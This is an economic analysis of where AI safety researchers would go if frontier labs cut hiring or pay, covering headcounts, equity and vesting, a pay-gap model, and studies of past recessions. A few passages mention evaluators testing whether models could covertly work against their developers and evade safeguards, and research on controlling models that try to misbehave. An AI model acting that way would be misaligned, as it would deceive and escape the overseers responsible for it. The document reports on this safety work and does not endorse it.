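# Where AI safety researchers would go if AI companies cut hiring and pay

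## Where AI safety researchers work and how they are paid

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers look inside a model to learn how it arrives at its answers, test whether it could carry out a cyberattack, or build checks that would catch it acting against its operators. Policy researchers study subjects such as safety standards and regulation. Many safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies pay them partly in shares. Others work for nonprofits, universities and government institutes, which have no shares to offer.

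If the labs cut staff, stopped hiring or paid less, some of their safety researchers might move to those other employers. It is hard to predict how many would go or whether anyone could afford to hire them, partly because some of the funding for nonprofit safety research comes from fortunes made in AI.

### A downturn that has not reached the labs

Cuts to hiring and pay at AI companies are hypothetical for now, but the wider technology industry is laying people off. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the monthly tally of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, lists 178,450 job cuts announced by US technology companies from January through November 2026, 16 percent more than in the same months of 2025 and more than in any other industry. But the pace has dropped. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts in November, 44 percent fewer than in November 2025, and employers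 across all industries have announced 41 percent fewer cuts this year than last.

Other trackers give different totals. According to Infobae's *El sector tecnológico ya despidió a más de 200.000 personas en 2026* (2026), TrueUp had counted 206,877 layoffs worldwide by mid-November, and Layoffs.fyi had counted 135,446 by late October. Some of the gap arises because TrueUp includes cuts that companies have announced but may not have carried out. Roger Lee, who founded Layoffs.fyi, thinks the big companies are cutting in other areas to pay for heavy spending on AI. If he is right, AI researchers can do well in a year when many other technology workers lose their jobs.

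Demand for programmers has also begun to recover. IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* cites an index of US software job postings from the jobs site Indeed, which rose from a low of 61.1 in May 2025 to 78.1 in October, still below its 2022 peak of 233.8. Senior-level postings have risen 19 percent since January 2022, while entry-level postings have fallen about 4 percent.

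The labs are growing quickly. Anthropic went from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to the registration statement summarized in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned in March to nearly double its workforce, to 8,000 by the end of the year, but the site is anonymous and the report may be wrong. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only among companies that focus mainly on AI, since Alphabet and Meta also run AI labs and have been public for years.

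There are exceptions, the largest being Meta, which cut about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, in May, according to Infobae. On November 13 Elon Musk's AI group dissolved the 60-person team behind the video features of Grok, its chatbot. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that OpenAI has moved its robotics staff into other groups, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, is telling employees to drop "side quests" ahead of a possible stock market listing. These look like decisions about where to spend rather than a hiring contraction, meaning a period in which frontier labs as a group cut staff, freeze hiring or lower pay. There was no sign of such a contraction by early December.

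The nonprofit sector is doing worse than the labs. Blumenfeld counts 22,487 job cuts announced this year across all US nonprofits, few of which have anything to do with AI. That is 22 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, but nearly four times the total for all of 2024.

### Four kinds of employer

Safety researchers at frontier labs work on unreleased models, with their company's computers and alongside the people who train those models. This access is the main professional reason to work there, and other employers cannot easily offer it.

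Nonprofits do much of the safety checking outside AI companies. METR, for example, measures what AI systems can do unaided, and Redwood Research works on ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave. Some nonprofits mostly train newcomers. Nonprofits that evaluate models need the companies' cooperation, and lately they have been getting more of it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements for staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people, who will stay on its payroll, for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. The outside staff will have access to source code, monitoring systems and versions of models saved partway through training,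 though thezvi argues that this is less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

A university group usually consists of a professor and a handful of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and a group of twenty is large. Government institutes are the newest kind of employer. The largest on the technical side is the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, which tests frontier models for the British government. Others include the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A few small companies fit none of these categories, such as Goodfire, which offers a platform for analyzing the internals of models.

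### How many there are

The most detailed public headcount of the field is probably one from September 2025. Its author searched for organizations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then checked their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The author describes the figure for each organization as an intuitive guess based on this information. The headcount is measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, or the same amount shared among several people.

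The total came to about 600 FTEs in technical safety research, at 67 active organizations, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100. Some of that increase is real, since the number of scholars who list AI governance as a field on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period. Some of it probably comes from a wider search, as the newer list includes organizations that the older one missed. The estimates for past years have also gone up with each revision, and one reader of the count estimated from the size of past corrections that the 2025 figure might be too low by 50 to 100 percent.

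The list gives a figure for every organization, so we can sort the technical researchers by employer. Without three closed organizations and one duplicate entry, the rows add up to 614 FTEs, close to the published total.

| Employer | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 15% |
| Universities | about 130 | 21% |
| Government institutes | about 50 | 8% |
| Nonprofits and small companies | about 340 | 56% |

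Of the 90 technical safety researchers at the labs, 40 work at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. On these numbers, 85 percent of technical safety researchers work outside the labs, so cuts to hiring and pay there would affect a small minority of the field.

That conclusion depends on the lab figures, which are the weakest part of the list. The author counted teams that work full-time on safety, judging partly by each company's published research, and conceded that this could miss many employees who do safety work part of the time. One reader said Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. The list also has ten policy staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic, which can't be right.

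Outside the labs, the list undercounts some groups and overcounts others. It omits many Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety without using the word. It counts 10 technical FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there said the center had about 18. It counts 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

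Nobody seems to have repeated the whole exercise in 2026, but Olson (2026) made a "rough estimate" of safety staffing at the labs in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short commentary on the column, she estimated that roughly 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

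The counts of 200 and 15 people at OpenAI are too far apart to be explained by six months of growth, so they must measure different things. Mentat complains, with some justification, that Olson's category is undefined. It may well include people who keep today's products from giving abusive or dangerous answers, which overlaps with research on advanced AI but is a different job.

The labs' share of the field depends heavily on which of the two counts is used. If Olson's 373 replaces the 2025 figures for those four companies, and Meta's 5 and the rest of the list stay the same, the labs' share of technical safety research rises from 15 percent to about 42 percent. That assumes all of Olson's people are technical researchers. If her number also covers policy staff, it should be compared with the whole field, technical and non-technical, and the labs' share is about 28 percent. Cuts could therefore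 displace somewhere between 100 and 400 people, and the number may be larger by now. Anthropic alone has nearly half as many employees today as all four companies had in Olson's count. At the upper end of the range, if half of the labs' safety researchers left for independent organizations, the technical workforce there would grow by more than a third.

### Shares, and when they turn into money

Labs pay staff in cash and equity, meaning company shares or rights to shares. The equity is often the larger part. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in one recent quarter, of which an estimated $1.1 billion was stock-based, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

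Equity comes in two common forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, so it gains value only if the share price rises above that. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once they meet certain conditions, so it is worth something at any share price above zero. At the end of September, Anthropic had options outstanding on 1.77 billion shares, at an average purchase price of $2.91, and had promised another 1.03 billion shares as stock units. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* multiplied the combined number of shares by the listing price of $83, divided by 5,300 employees and got nearly $44 million per employee.

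That average does not represent typical pay, as NDTV Profit warns. The value is concentrated among people who joined early or in top positions. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each. At $83 a share, that grant would be worth about $1.1 billion after he had paid for the shares, or about 26 times the supposed average. A safety researcher who joined in the summer of 2026 is in a very different position, and the public figures do not show how large a typical grant to such a person is.

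Employees also receive equity slowly, through vesting, the schedule by which promised equity becomes their own. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a quarter of Rao's options vested after one year, and the rest were to vest monthly over the next three. If he had left after eleven months, he would have received none of them. Some awards carry a second condition. The stock units of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could not vest until the company's registration for the stock market took effect, however long he had served.

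Employees often cannot sell their vested shares right away. A stock market listing is usually followed by a lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares. Most existing holders of Anthropic stock face a lock-up of up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Before a listing, employees of a private company can seldom sell except in a tender offer, an arranged sale of shares to investors. IBTimes UK reports that in a tender offer completed in April 2026, current and former Anthropic employees and other selected shareholders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion. Those who sold then received less than a third of the November listing price, but they had the money seven months earlier.

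Donor-advised funds connect the pay of lab staff to the budgets of nonprofits. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account to which a donor irrevocably gives money or shares, and from which grants go out later. An engineer who puts $1 million of shares into one can recommend years later that it support a university group, but cannot take the money back to live on. A pledge is a much weaker commitment. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, but the promise is not binding, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

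### Four events that are easy to confuse

News about jobs at AI companies tends to run together several events that would affect safety researchers quite differently.

In a general layoff, a company cuts staff across many departments at once, as Meta did in May. The people laid off lose their salaries and unvested equity on the same day, and they look for work at the same time as their former colleagues. They can usually look for a job at a rival lab, but that option would be gone if most of the labs cut staff together.

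In a hiring freeze, current employees keep their jobs. The people affected are those not yet hired, such as doctoral students about to graduate or nonprofit researchers still negotiating an offer. Independent organizations might first notice more applications and fewer resignations, with hardly anyone arriving from the labs. A freeze also gets much less press attention than a layoff, so it could be well under way before outsiders noticed.

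Equity can lose value even when a company is doing well. In August several of Anthropic's backers expected it to list at $2 trillion or more, but by late October existing investors expected between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Third-quarter revenue had risen by nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter. An employee who had counted on the August figure was down by an eighth to a quarter on paper, without any change in job or salary, but was still ahead compared with May, when private investors had valued the company at $965 billion. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, which took the valuation back to about $2 trillion, then fell to around $99 within hours. Such swings can raise or lower how much money a researcher would give up by leaving, even within a month.

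Closing one safety team while the rest of the company grows is not a hiring contraction, though such closures get the most attention in the AI safety world. It is often unclear whether a team has closed at all. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Dismissals of individuals are different from both team closures and hiring contractions. Three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in the autumn say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

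People who leave a lab in these circumstances may be angry with the company or disagree with its direction, and other labs are still hiring when they go. People who lose their jobs when labs are cutting back may have been happy to stay, but they have far fewer labs to apply to.

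## Theory: how falling pay and equity change a researcher's choice of employer

Economists usually analyze a decision to leave a job as a choice between the current job and the best one available elsewhere. For a safety researcher at a lab, that choice depends on at least salary, expected equity, job security, research access and mission.

Expected equity is the value of the shares that would vest over the coming year if she stayed, minus whatever she would have to pay for them. Shares that vested earlier are normally hers wherever she works, so they don't belong in this sum, though they affect how much risk she can afford to take. The chance of keeping the job matters because a layoff would end both her salary and her vesting. These money terms fit into one line:

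gap = p × (S + E) − N

Here p is the probability that she keeps the lab job for the year, S is the lab salary, E is the equity that would vest, and N is the salary at a nonprofit. The gap is the pay she gives up by moving. Research access and mission have no market price, so the model uses the amount of money each is worth to her. She moves if the nonprofit's work is worth more to her than the gap plus the value of the unreleased models and computing power she would lose.

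Researchers who care about mission may still prefer a lab to a nonprofit. Many safety researchers joined a lab because they thought they could do more good there, and the labs recruit on that basis. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before listing their shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, legally required to weigh its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic reportedly screens for people who care about this. According to Fortune (2026), interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous site that they had admitted they would be unhappy. Candidates can easily give insincere answers, but if the screening works at all, Anthropic's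 staff should be less likely than most to quit over a falling share price.

A downturn can also change researchers' access to resources such as computing power. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. If a lab short of money cut the share of computing power that goes to safety, its safety researchers would have less reason to stay, even if their pay didn't change.

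### What scientists will give up for the work

A compensating wage differential is the extra pay people require to take a job with a drawback, or the pay they give up for a job with an appealing feature. Adam Smith described the idea in 1776. It explains why night shifts tend to pay more than day shifts, and it predicts that researchers will accept less money from an employer whose work they prefer.

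The classic measurement for scientists is Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (*Management Science*, 2004). Stern studied whether biologists accept lower pay from employers that let them pursue and publish their own research. Simply comparing salaries across scientists can't answer this, because the best ones tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom. Freedom can therefore appear to involve no pay cut.

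Stern avoided the problem by surveying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and comparing the offers made to the same person, which held ability constant. Offers with more scientific freedom paid less, and those that allowed the researcher to publish paid about a quarter less. Without the adjustment for individual ability, the pattern disappeared.

His discount is a net figure, because employers that take part in open science may also get more out of their researchers by hearing of discoveries earlier, and may share some of the gain as higher pay. Higher productivity and higher pay go together especially clearly at AI labs, which offer safety researchers much more money as well as access to unreleased models that makes them more productive. So a researcher who prefers a nonprofit for its independence usually has to give up both pay and access.

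It would be a stretch to apply Stern's percentage directly to AI.

His sample was small, and the biologists in it were choosing between ordinary professional salaries. Someone who would give up a quarter of $80,000 to publish freely might not give up a quarter of $1.5 million. Researchers who would take almost any pay cut to work at a nonprofit have mostly done so already. When the pay gap narrows, the people who move are those for whom the nonprofit's work is worth less than the old gap but more than the new one. We cannot tell from the theory how many such people there are.

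### A worked example

Suppose a lab pays a safety researcher $350,000 in salary and $1.2 million a year in equity. Both figures are assumptions. A nonprofit offers her $503,000, the reported top of the pay range at METR. She would give up $1,047,000 a year by moving. If the lab's shares then fell by 70 percent, her equity would be worth $360,000 a year and the gap would shrink to $207,000.

The table repeats the calculation for a nonprofit that pays $200,000 and for a lab where she has a 15 percent chance of losing her job. It pessimistically assumes that she earns nothing for the whole year if the lab lays her off.

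| Situation at the lab | Expected lab pay | Gap to a $503,000 nonprofit job | Gap to a $200,000 nonprofit job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $1,550,000 | $1,047,000 | $1,350,000 |
| 15% layoff risk | $1,317,500 | $814,500 | $1,117,500 |
| Equity down 70% | $710,000 | $207,000 | $510,000 |
| Equity down 70% and 15% layoff risk | $603,500 | $100,500 | $403,500 |
| Equity worthless | $350,000 | −$153,000 | $150,000 |

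Before the fall, moving to the $503,000 nonprofit job means a pay cut of about two thirds. After it, the cut is 29 percent, not far from the discount Stern measured. That job pays more than the lab only once her equity has lost about 87 percent of its value. Moving to the $200,000 job still means a 72 percent cut after the fall. Her lab salary alone is more than $200,000, so the lab would pay more even if her equity became worthless. A nonprofit's salary scale may therefore affect a researcher's choice as much as anything that happens at the labs.

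The layoff risk makes less difference than the fall in equity, and the table probably exaggerates it. If she could start the $503,000 job immediately after a layoff, the gap in the fourth row would be about $176,000 instead of $100,500. The calculation also assumes the nonprofit job is perfectly safe, which overstates its security if some of the nonprofit's donors own the same falling shares. Taxes would shrink all the gaps, because the top portion of a high income is taxed at the highest rate.

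The assumed lab pay is plausible for someone who joined recently. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, Anthropic pays staff software engineers base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000. Visa filings summarized in Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore* show pay of $112,778 to $500,000 for researchers in reinforcement learning, a method of training models with rewards. Neither range includes equity.

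The best check on the equity figure is the quarterly staff cost that TechRadar reported, which works out at about $1.3 million a year per employee, including some $830,000 in stock. The stock portion is below the assumed $1.2 million, but it excludes restricted stock units, whose cost Anthropic could not count until it listed. The company had $23.7 billion of that expense still to record, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The true average is therefore higher, though senior staff pull it up.

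The example greatly understates the pay of people who joined a little earlier. Weinberg calculates in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee awarded options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million of stock on average, once it vests. If that grant vests evenly over four years, it is worth about $16 million a year. After a 70 percent fall, it would still be worth about $5 million a year, ten times METR's top salary. No plausible fall in the share price would make the nonprofit job's pay competitive for this employee before the grant finishes vesting in 2028.

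### Reasons to stay put

Even a researcher whose gap has narrowed to $207,000 has good reasons to wait. She can still resign next month, but once she resigns she can't get her unvested shares back. If she thinks there is an even chance that the shares will return to their old price, her expected equity for the year rises from $360,000 to $780,000, and the gap widens to $627,000. The market price already reflects investors' expectations about a recovery, so she would have to be more optimistic than they are, as employees often are about their own company.

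Vesting dates also give researchers a reason to stay, especially those near the end of their first year who have no vested shares yet. Once shares vest every month, no single date matters much. At least four fifths of Anthropic's employees have joined since the end of 2024, judging by its headcount. Most of its stock units take four years to vest, so most employees still have years of vesting left.

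Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, thinks this already keeps people from leaving. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. But money can't be the whole explanation. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* cites research from May 2025, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of today's value. Of the employees hired between 2021 and early 2023, Anthropic had kept 80 percent after two years, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. Google DeepMind nearly matched Anthropic even though its parent, Alphabet, was already a mature public company whose shares had far less room to grow.

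A researcher who decides to leave may have better-paid options than a nonprofit. In 2025 Microsoft reportedly hired about two dozen people from Google DeepMind, and in competitive cases it offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 with nearly $2 million in stock on joining, according to TechRepublic. A fall in share prices can make a rival lab's offer more attractive. If her lab's shares fell 70 percent, a grant once worth $1.2 million would be worth $360,000. A rival whose shares had fallen as far could still offer her a new grant worth $1.2 million at the new price. Her own lab could also give her extra shares to make up the difference.

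Those offers depend on the rivals doing better than her own employer, or at least still hiring. AI shares tend to fall together. The day after Anthropic listed, Nvidia, AMD, Intel and the data-center company CoreWeave each fell at least 2 percent before the market opened, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, fell more than 5 percent, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. A slump across the sector would weaken offers from several labs at once. Trading firms and hedge funds, which also hire people with these skills, pay mostly in cash, so their offers would lose less value. Some researchers would find that work pointless, but a nonprofit paying $200,000 would still have to compete with those offers.

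### Contracts that restrict leavers

Exit terms can also change the comparison. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Under terms like these, employees who leave may lose even their vested shares, so leaving could cost them far more than the worked example suggests.

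OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the report and released former employees from them. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Still, a promise of silence is a particular problem for safety researchers, because an independent evaluator may need to publish unflattering results about a former employer's models.

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce these clauses against ordinary employees, but British courts can. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some of its UK staff under non-competes lasting six months, or a year for some senior researchers, and that it kept paying them during that time.

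These clauses could slow or hasten a move to a nonprofit, depending on their wording. A clause that covers only commercial rivals would keep a researcher out of OpenAI for a year but let her start at a university the next day. If the wording is vague, a small nonprofit may wait until the clause expires rather than dispute it with Google's lawyers.

### How Anthropic's staff can sell

Anthropic's listing is the clearest current example of how equity terms affect these choices. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, the shares were priced at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17. The next morning they fell as much as 10 percent in premarket trading.

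Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its annual results early in 2027, according to Mint. Someone who sells the maximum both times will still have more than half of their original holding. The largest of the later stages, according to Financial Express, allows holders to sell up to 3 billion shares after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by mid-May. The seven founders must generally wait up to a year, though they may transfer up to 29 percent of their holdings from the spring.

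After the first two opportunities to sell, most employees must use advance trading plans, which commit them in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. US rules require at least 30 days between setting up a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. They can set up a plan only in a five-day window around quarterly results. Companies usually apply such rules only to senior executives, who are the most likely to know things that investors don't.

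A researcher who reacted to a price fall in March might therefore have to wait until the next results, perhaps in late April or May, and then another 60 days, so she might not have the cash until July. If she needed that money to live on a nonprofit salary, the wait could delay her move by several months, and the price could fall further in the meantime. A plan she had set up earlier would help only if its price limits still allowed a sale.

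Anthropic has told investors that failure to retain key staff is a business risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and that competition for qualified employees is exceptionally intense, according to Free Press Journal. Technology companies routinely include such warnings when they go public, so the warnings are of little use for estimating how many people would leave if the shares fell.

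OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but by the end of September Altman had signaled that the company would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Because its shares have no daily price, employees may not learn that their equity has lost value until the next funding round or tender offer, so they would probably react to the same slump later than Anthropic's staff.

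### Why it matters who has already sold

A fall in the share price reduces the value of a lab researcher's unvested shares, so she gives up less by leaving. It also reduces the value of any vested shares she has kept, which may be the savings that would let her accept lower pay. This second effect is smaller for someone who has already sold most of her vested shares.

A researcher who had 50,000 vested shares in April 2026 and sold half of them in that month's tender offer, at $25.91 each, would have received about $648,000 before tax. At the first-day closing price in November, that money and her remaining shares would have been worth a total of $3.1 million. A colleague who started with the same number of shares and sold none would have had $4.9 million.

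Suppose the price drops 70 percent from the listing price, to $24.90. That is slightly below the tender offer price, so the colleague has about $1.25 million and the one who sold has about $1.27 million. But half of the seller's money is already in cash, enough to cover the $207,000 annual gap to the METR salary for about three years, before tax. The colleague has lost more than $3.6 million on paper in a short time and may be able to sell only a little at a time. She has more reason to stay, keep drawing a lab salary and hope that the price recovers.

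Employees who joined earlier have had more chances to sell. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 percent of the shares of people who had been there at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone who joined in 2022 could have sold shares in that buyback, in the April tender offer and on the day of the listing. Her first grant has probably finished vesting. She could afford to work at a nonprofit whether the shares rose or fell, so if she is still at Anthropic, she probably wants to be there and may stay through a slump.

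Someone who joined in the summer of 2026 may have no vested shares, and so no proceeds from earlier sales to rely on. A fall in the share price would cut the value of all the equity she had been promised. She has the most financial reason to look for another job, but the obvious choice would be a rival lab offering a new equity grant. The people most likely to move to nonprofits because of a fall are probably those who have sold enough shares to feel secure but still have enough unvested equity that its value had kept them from leaving.

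### Predictions for four kinds of event

A layoff changes the choice more than any fall in pay, because a researcher who has lost her job compares a nonprofit salary with whatever else she can get, rather than with an offer of $710,000 or $1.55 million. Studies of past recessions give some idea of where skilled workers go in that position.

A cut in salary has a much smaller effect than a fall in equity. If the lab in the example cut salaries by 20 percent and left equity alone, the gap to the METR job would fall by $70,000, to $977,000. A 20 percent fall in equity would reduce it by $240,000. But people pay rent and school fees out of salary, and they may take a pay cut as a sign of layoffs to come, so a salary cut could affect their choice somewhat more than its dollar amount alone would.

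| Event | Predicted movement from labs to independent organizations | Who is most likely to move | Main force against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General layoff at most labs | Strong increase, with many people looking at once | Laid-off staff who have savings or a strong preference for safety work | Offers from large technology companies and finance |
| Hiring freeze | Little change among current lab staff; fewer people leave independent organizations for labs | New graduates who would otherwise have joined a lab | Lab staff hold on to their jobs because they could not easily return |
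| Large fall in equity, with no job cuts | Small to moderate increase, mostly after a delay | Staff who have sold some shares but still have unvested equity | Lost savings, hope of a recovery and new share grants from labs |
| Cut in salary alone | Small increase | Recent joiners with little equity | Equity still makes up most of lab pay |

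## Studies of earlier recessions: where skilled workers went

The frontier labs have never been through a hiring contraction, but economists have studied how other skilled people reacted when their usual employers became less attractive. The best of these studies use natural experiments, in which researchers compare people affected by an event outside their control with similar people who were not affected. A recession can be such an event. For example, students who finished their degrees in 1990 faced a worse job market than those who finished in 1988 but were presumably no less able.

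### Public employers got better recruits, but not more of them

Schools and universities usually have steadier budgets than private companies, so a recession should make their jobs relatively attractive. *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers* (Nagler, Piopiunik and West, 2019) tested this with data on almost 32,600 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in Florida's public schools, whose careers had begun in 40 different years. It estimated how much each teacher improved pupils' test scores, adjusting for the pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds, then compared teachers who had started in a recession with equally experienced teachers who had not.

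Teachers who started during recessions were better at teaching math by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a typical teacher from the 50th percentile of teachers to about the 54th. Their advantage in reading was about half as large.

These averages include everyone who started in a recession, and most of them would probably have become teachers anyway. The people who came only because of the recession must have been better than the average suggests:

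average gain = share who came because of the recession × their advantage over the people they displaced

If 10 percent of the new teachers came because of the recession, they must have been about 1.1 standard deviations better than the people they displaced. If half did, the advantage was only 0.22 standard deviations. The authors think 10 percent is more realistic than 100 percent, but they could not measure the share.

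The formula assumes that each extra recruit displaced somebody. That seems about right for Florida, where the number of new teachers did not clearly rise or fall with the economy. With only 40 starting years to compare, a modest change could have gone undetected.

One weakness is that the test scores begin in 2001. If the worst teachers who started in the recession of the mid-1970s had quit by then, the remaining ones would look better than the original group. This could be checked only for teachers who started more recently. Among those who left teaching, those who had started in a recession were better than the others, so departures reduced the recession group's advantage, at least in those years.

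*The Allocation of Talent over the Business Cycle* (Böhm and Watzinger, 2015) studies economists with doctorates, who are more like safety researchers because they can work for a university or earn more in business. An earlier version, a chapter of Böhm's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on the Allocation of Talent* (Boehm, 2013), covers 13,624 people who received doctorates from 30 leading US universities between 1955 and 1994. Böhm and Watzinger counted each person's journal articles over the next ten years, giving more weight to prestigious journals and dividing the credit among coauthors.

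The study looked separately at the economy in the year people applied to a doctoral program and in the year they graduated, about six years later. Academics who had applied in a typical recession, which the study defines as a 2.5 percentage point rise in unemployment, went on to publish 17 percent more than those who had applied in an average year. Doctoral programs did not take more students in recessions, so more applicants competed for the same places.

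The gain was small in absolute terms. The average academic in the sample published the equivalent of about half an article in the *American Economic Review*, one of the field's top journals, in ten years, and 17 percent of that is about a twelfth of an article. But the average includes the 45 percent of academics who published nothing in the journals counted, and the gain was largest among the most productive.

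The results for the year of graduation are more relevant to a contraction at the labs, because by then the economists were choosing an employer. In a typical recession, the share who stayed in academia rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 60 percent. Those who stayed published 14 percent more than academics who had graduated in an average year. Among graduates of the six top-ranked departments, the share who stayed rose by about 7 points, perhaps because these graduates could move most easily between universities and business.

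The 3-point figure is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how a downturn moves researchers towards public-interest work, but it depends heavily on how academics are defined. People counted as academics if they appeared in a faculty directory or belonged to the American Economic Association, which also has members outside universities. Counting only people in the directory reduces the increase to about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

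In both studies, a downturn changed who got the public jobs more than how many people got them. The same could happen at independent safety organizations. Suppose a nonprofit has ten openings and fills three of them with people from labs. It still grows by ten, but three applicants it would otherwise have hired have to look elsewhere. The nonprofit gains whatever the lab researchers can do that those three could not. If those three then give up on safety research, the field has fewer people than it would have had.

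An employer can also end up with better recruits in a recession by hiring fewer people and picking only the best. Nagler and colleagues doubt that this happened in Florida, because hiring did not clearly fall and schools find it hard to judge applicants who have never taught. A safety nonprofit may be better at choosing, because it can read an applicant's papers and code. If its budget shrank, it might therefore hire fewer but stronger people than before.

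### Early-stage startups lost applicants

Small employers without steady funding fared very differently in the spring of 2020. *Flight to Safety* (Bernstein, Townsend and Xu, 2020) uses records of each user's searches and applications on AngelList Talent, a recruitment site for startups and other technology companies. It compares the same person's behavior before and after March 13, when the US government declared a national emergency over Covid-19.

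After that date, the average size of the companies people searched for rose by 29 percent, and people became 20 percent more likely to search for companies with more than 500 employees. They also lowered their minimum salaries, considered more kinds of work and more locations, and were more willing to take part-time jobs or internships. Many seem to have been ready to accept less money from an employer they expected to survive.

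Early-stage startups received fewer applications even for job ads they had posted before the emergency and left unchanged. Most of the missing applicants were people the site's algorithm rated highly for their experience, skills and education. This could be because such people have other options and can avoid a risky employer. According to the 2024 version of the article, new job seekers did not make up for the loss, and hiring at less-established startups suffered.

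The study's evidence on hiring is indirect, since AngelList records whether a company asked to talk to an applicant but not whether it hired them. The study also covers only a few months of an unusual crisis. It found no such shift in the same months of 2019, which makes a seasonal pattern unlikely. Still, changing a search filter takes a few seconds, and people may be more cautious when they search than when they have a real offer.

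The economists and teachers moved towards modestly paid public jobs, while the AngelList users moved towards large companies. These results are compatible if people in a downturn look for employers that can keep paying them. Florida's schools need teachers as long as they have pupils. *Recruiting talented researchers is easier in recessions*, a 2014 article by Böhm and Watzinger for the London School of Economics, shows that when total demand for new PhD economists falls, universities make a larger share of the job offers. An early-stage startup, by contrast, may need to raise money from investors within the year to pay its staff.

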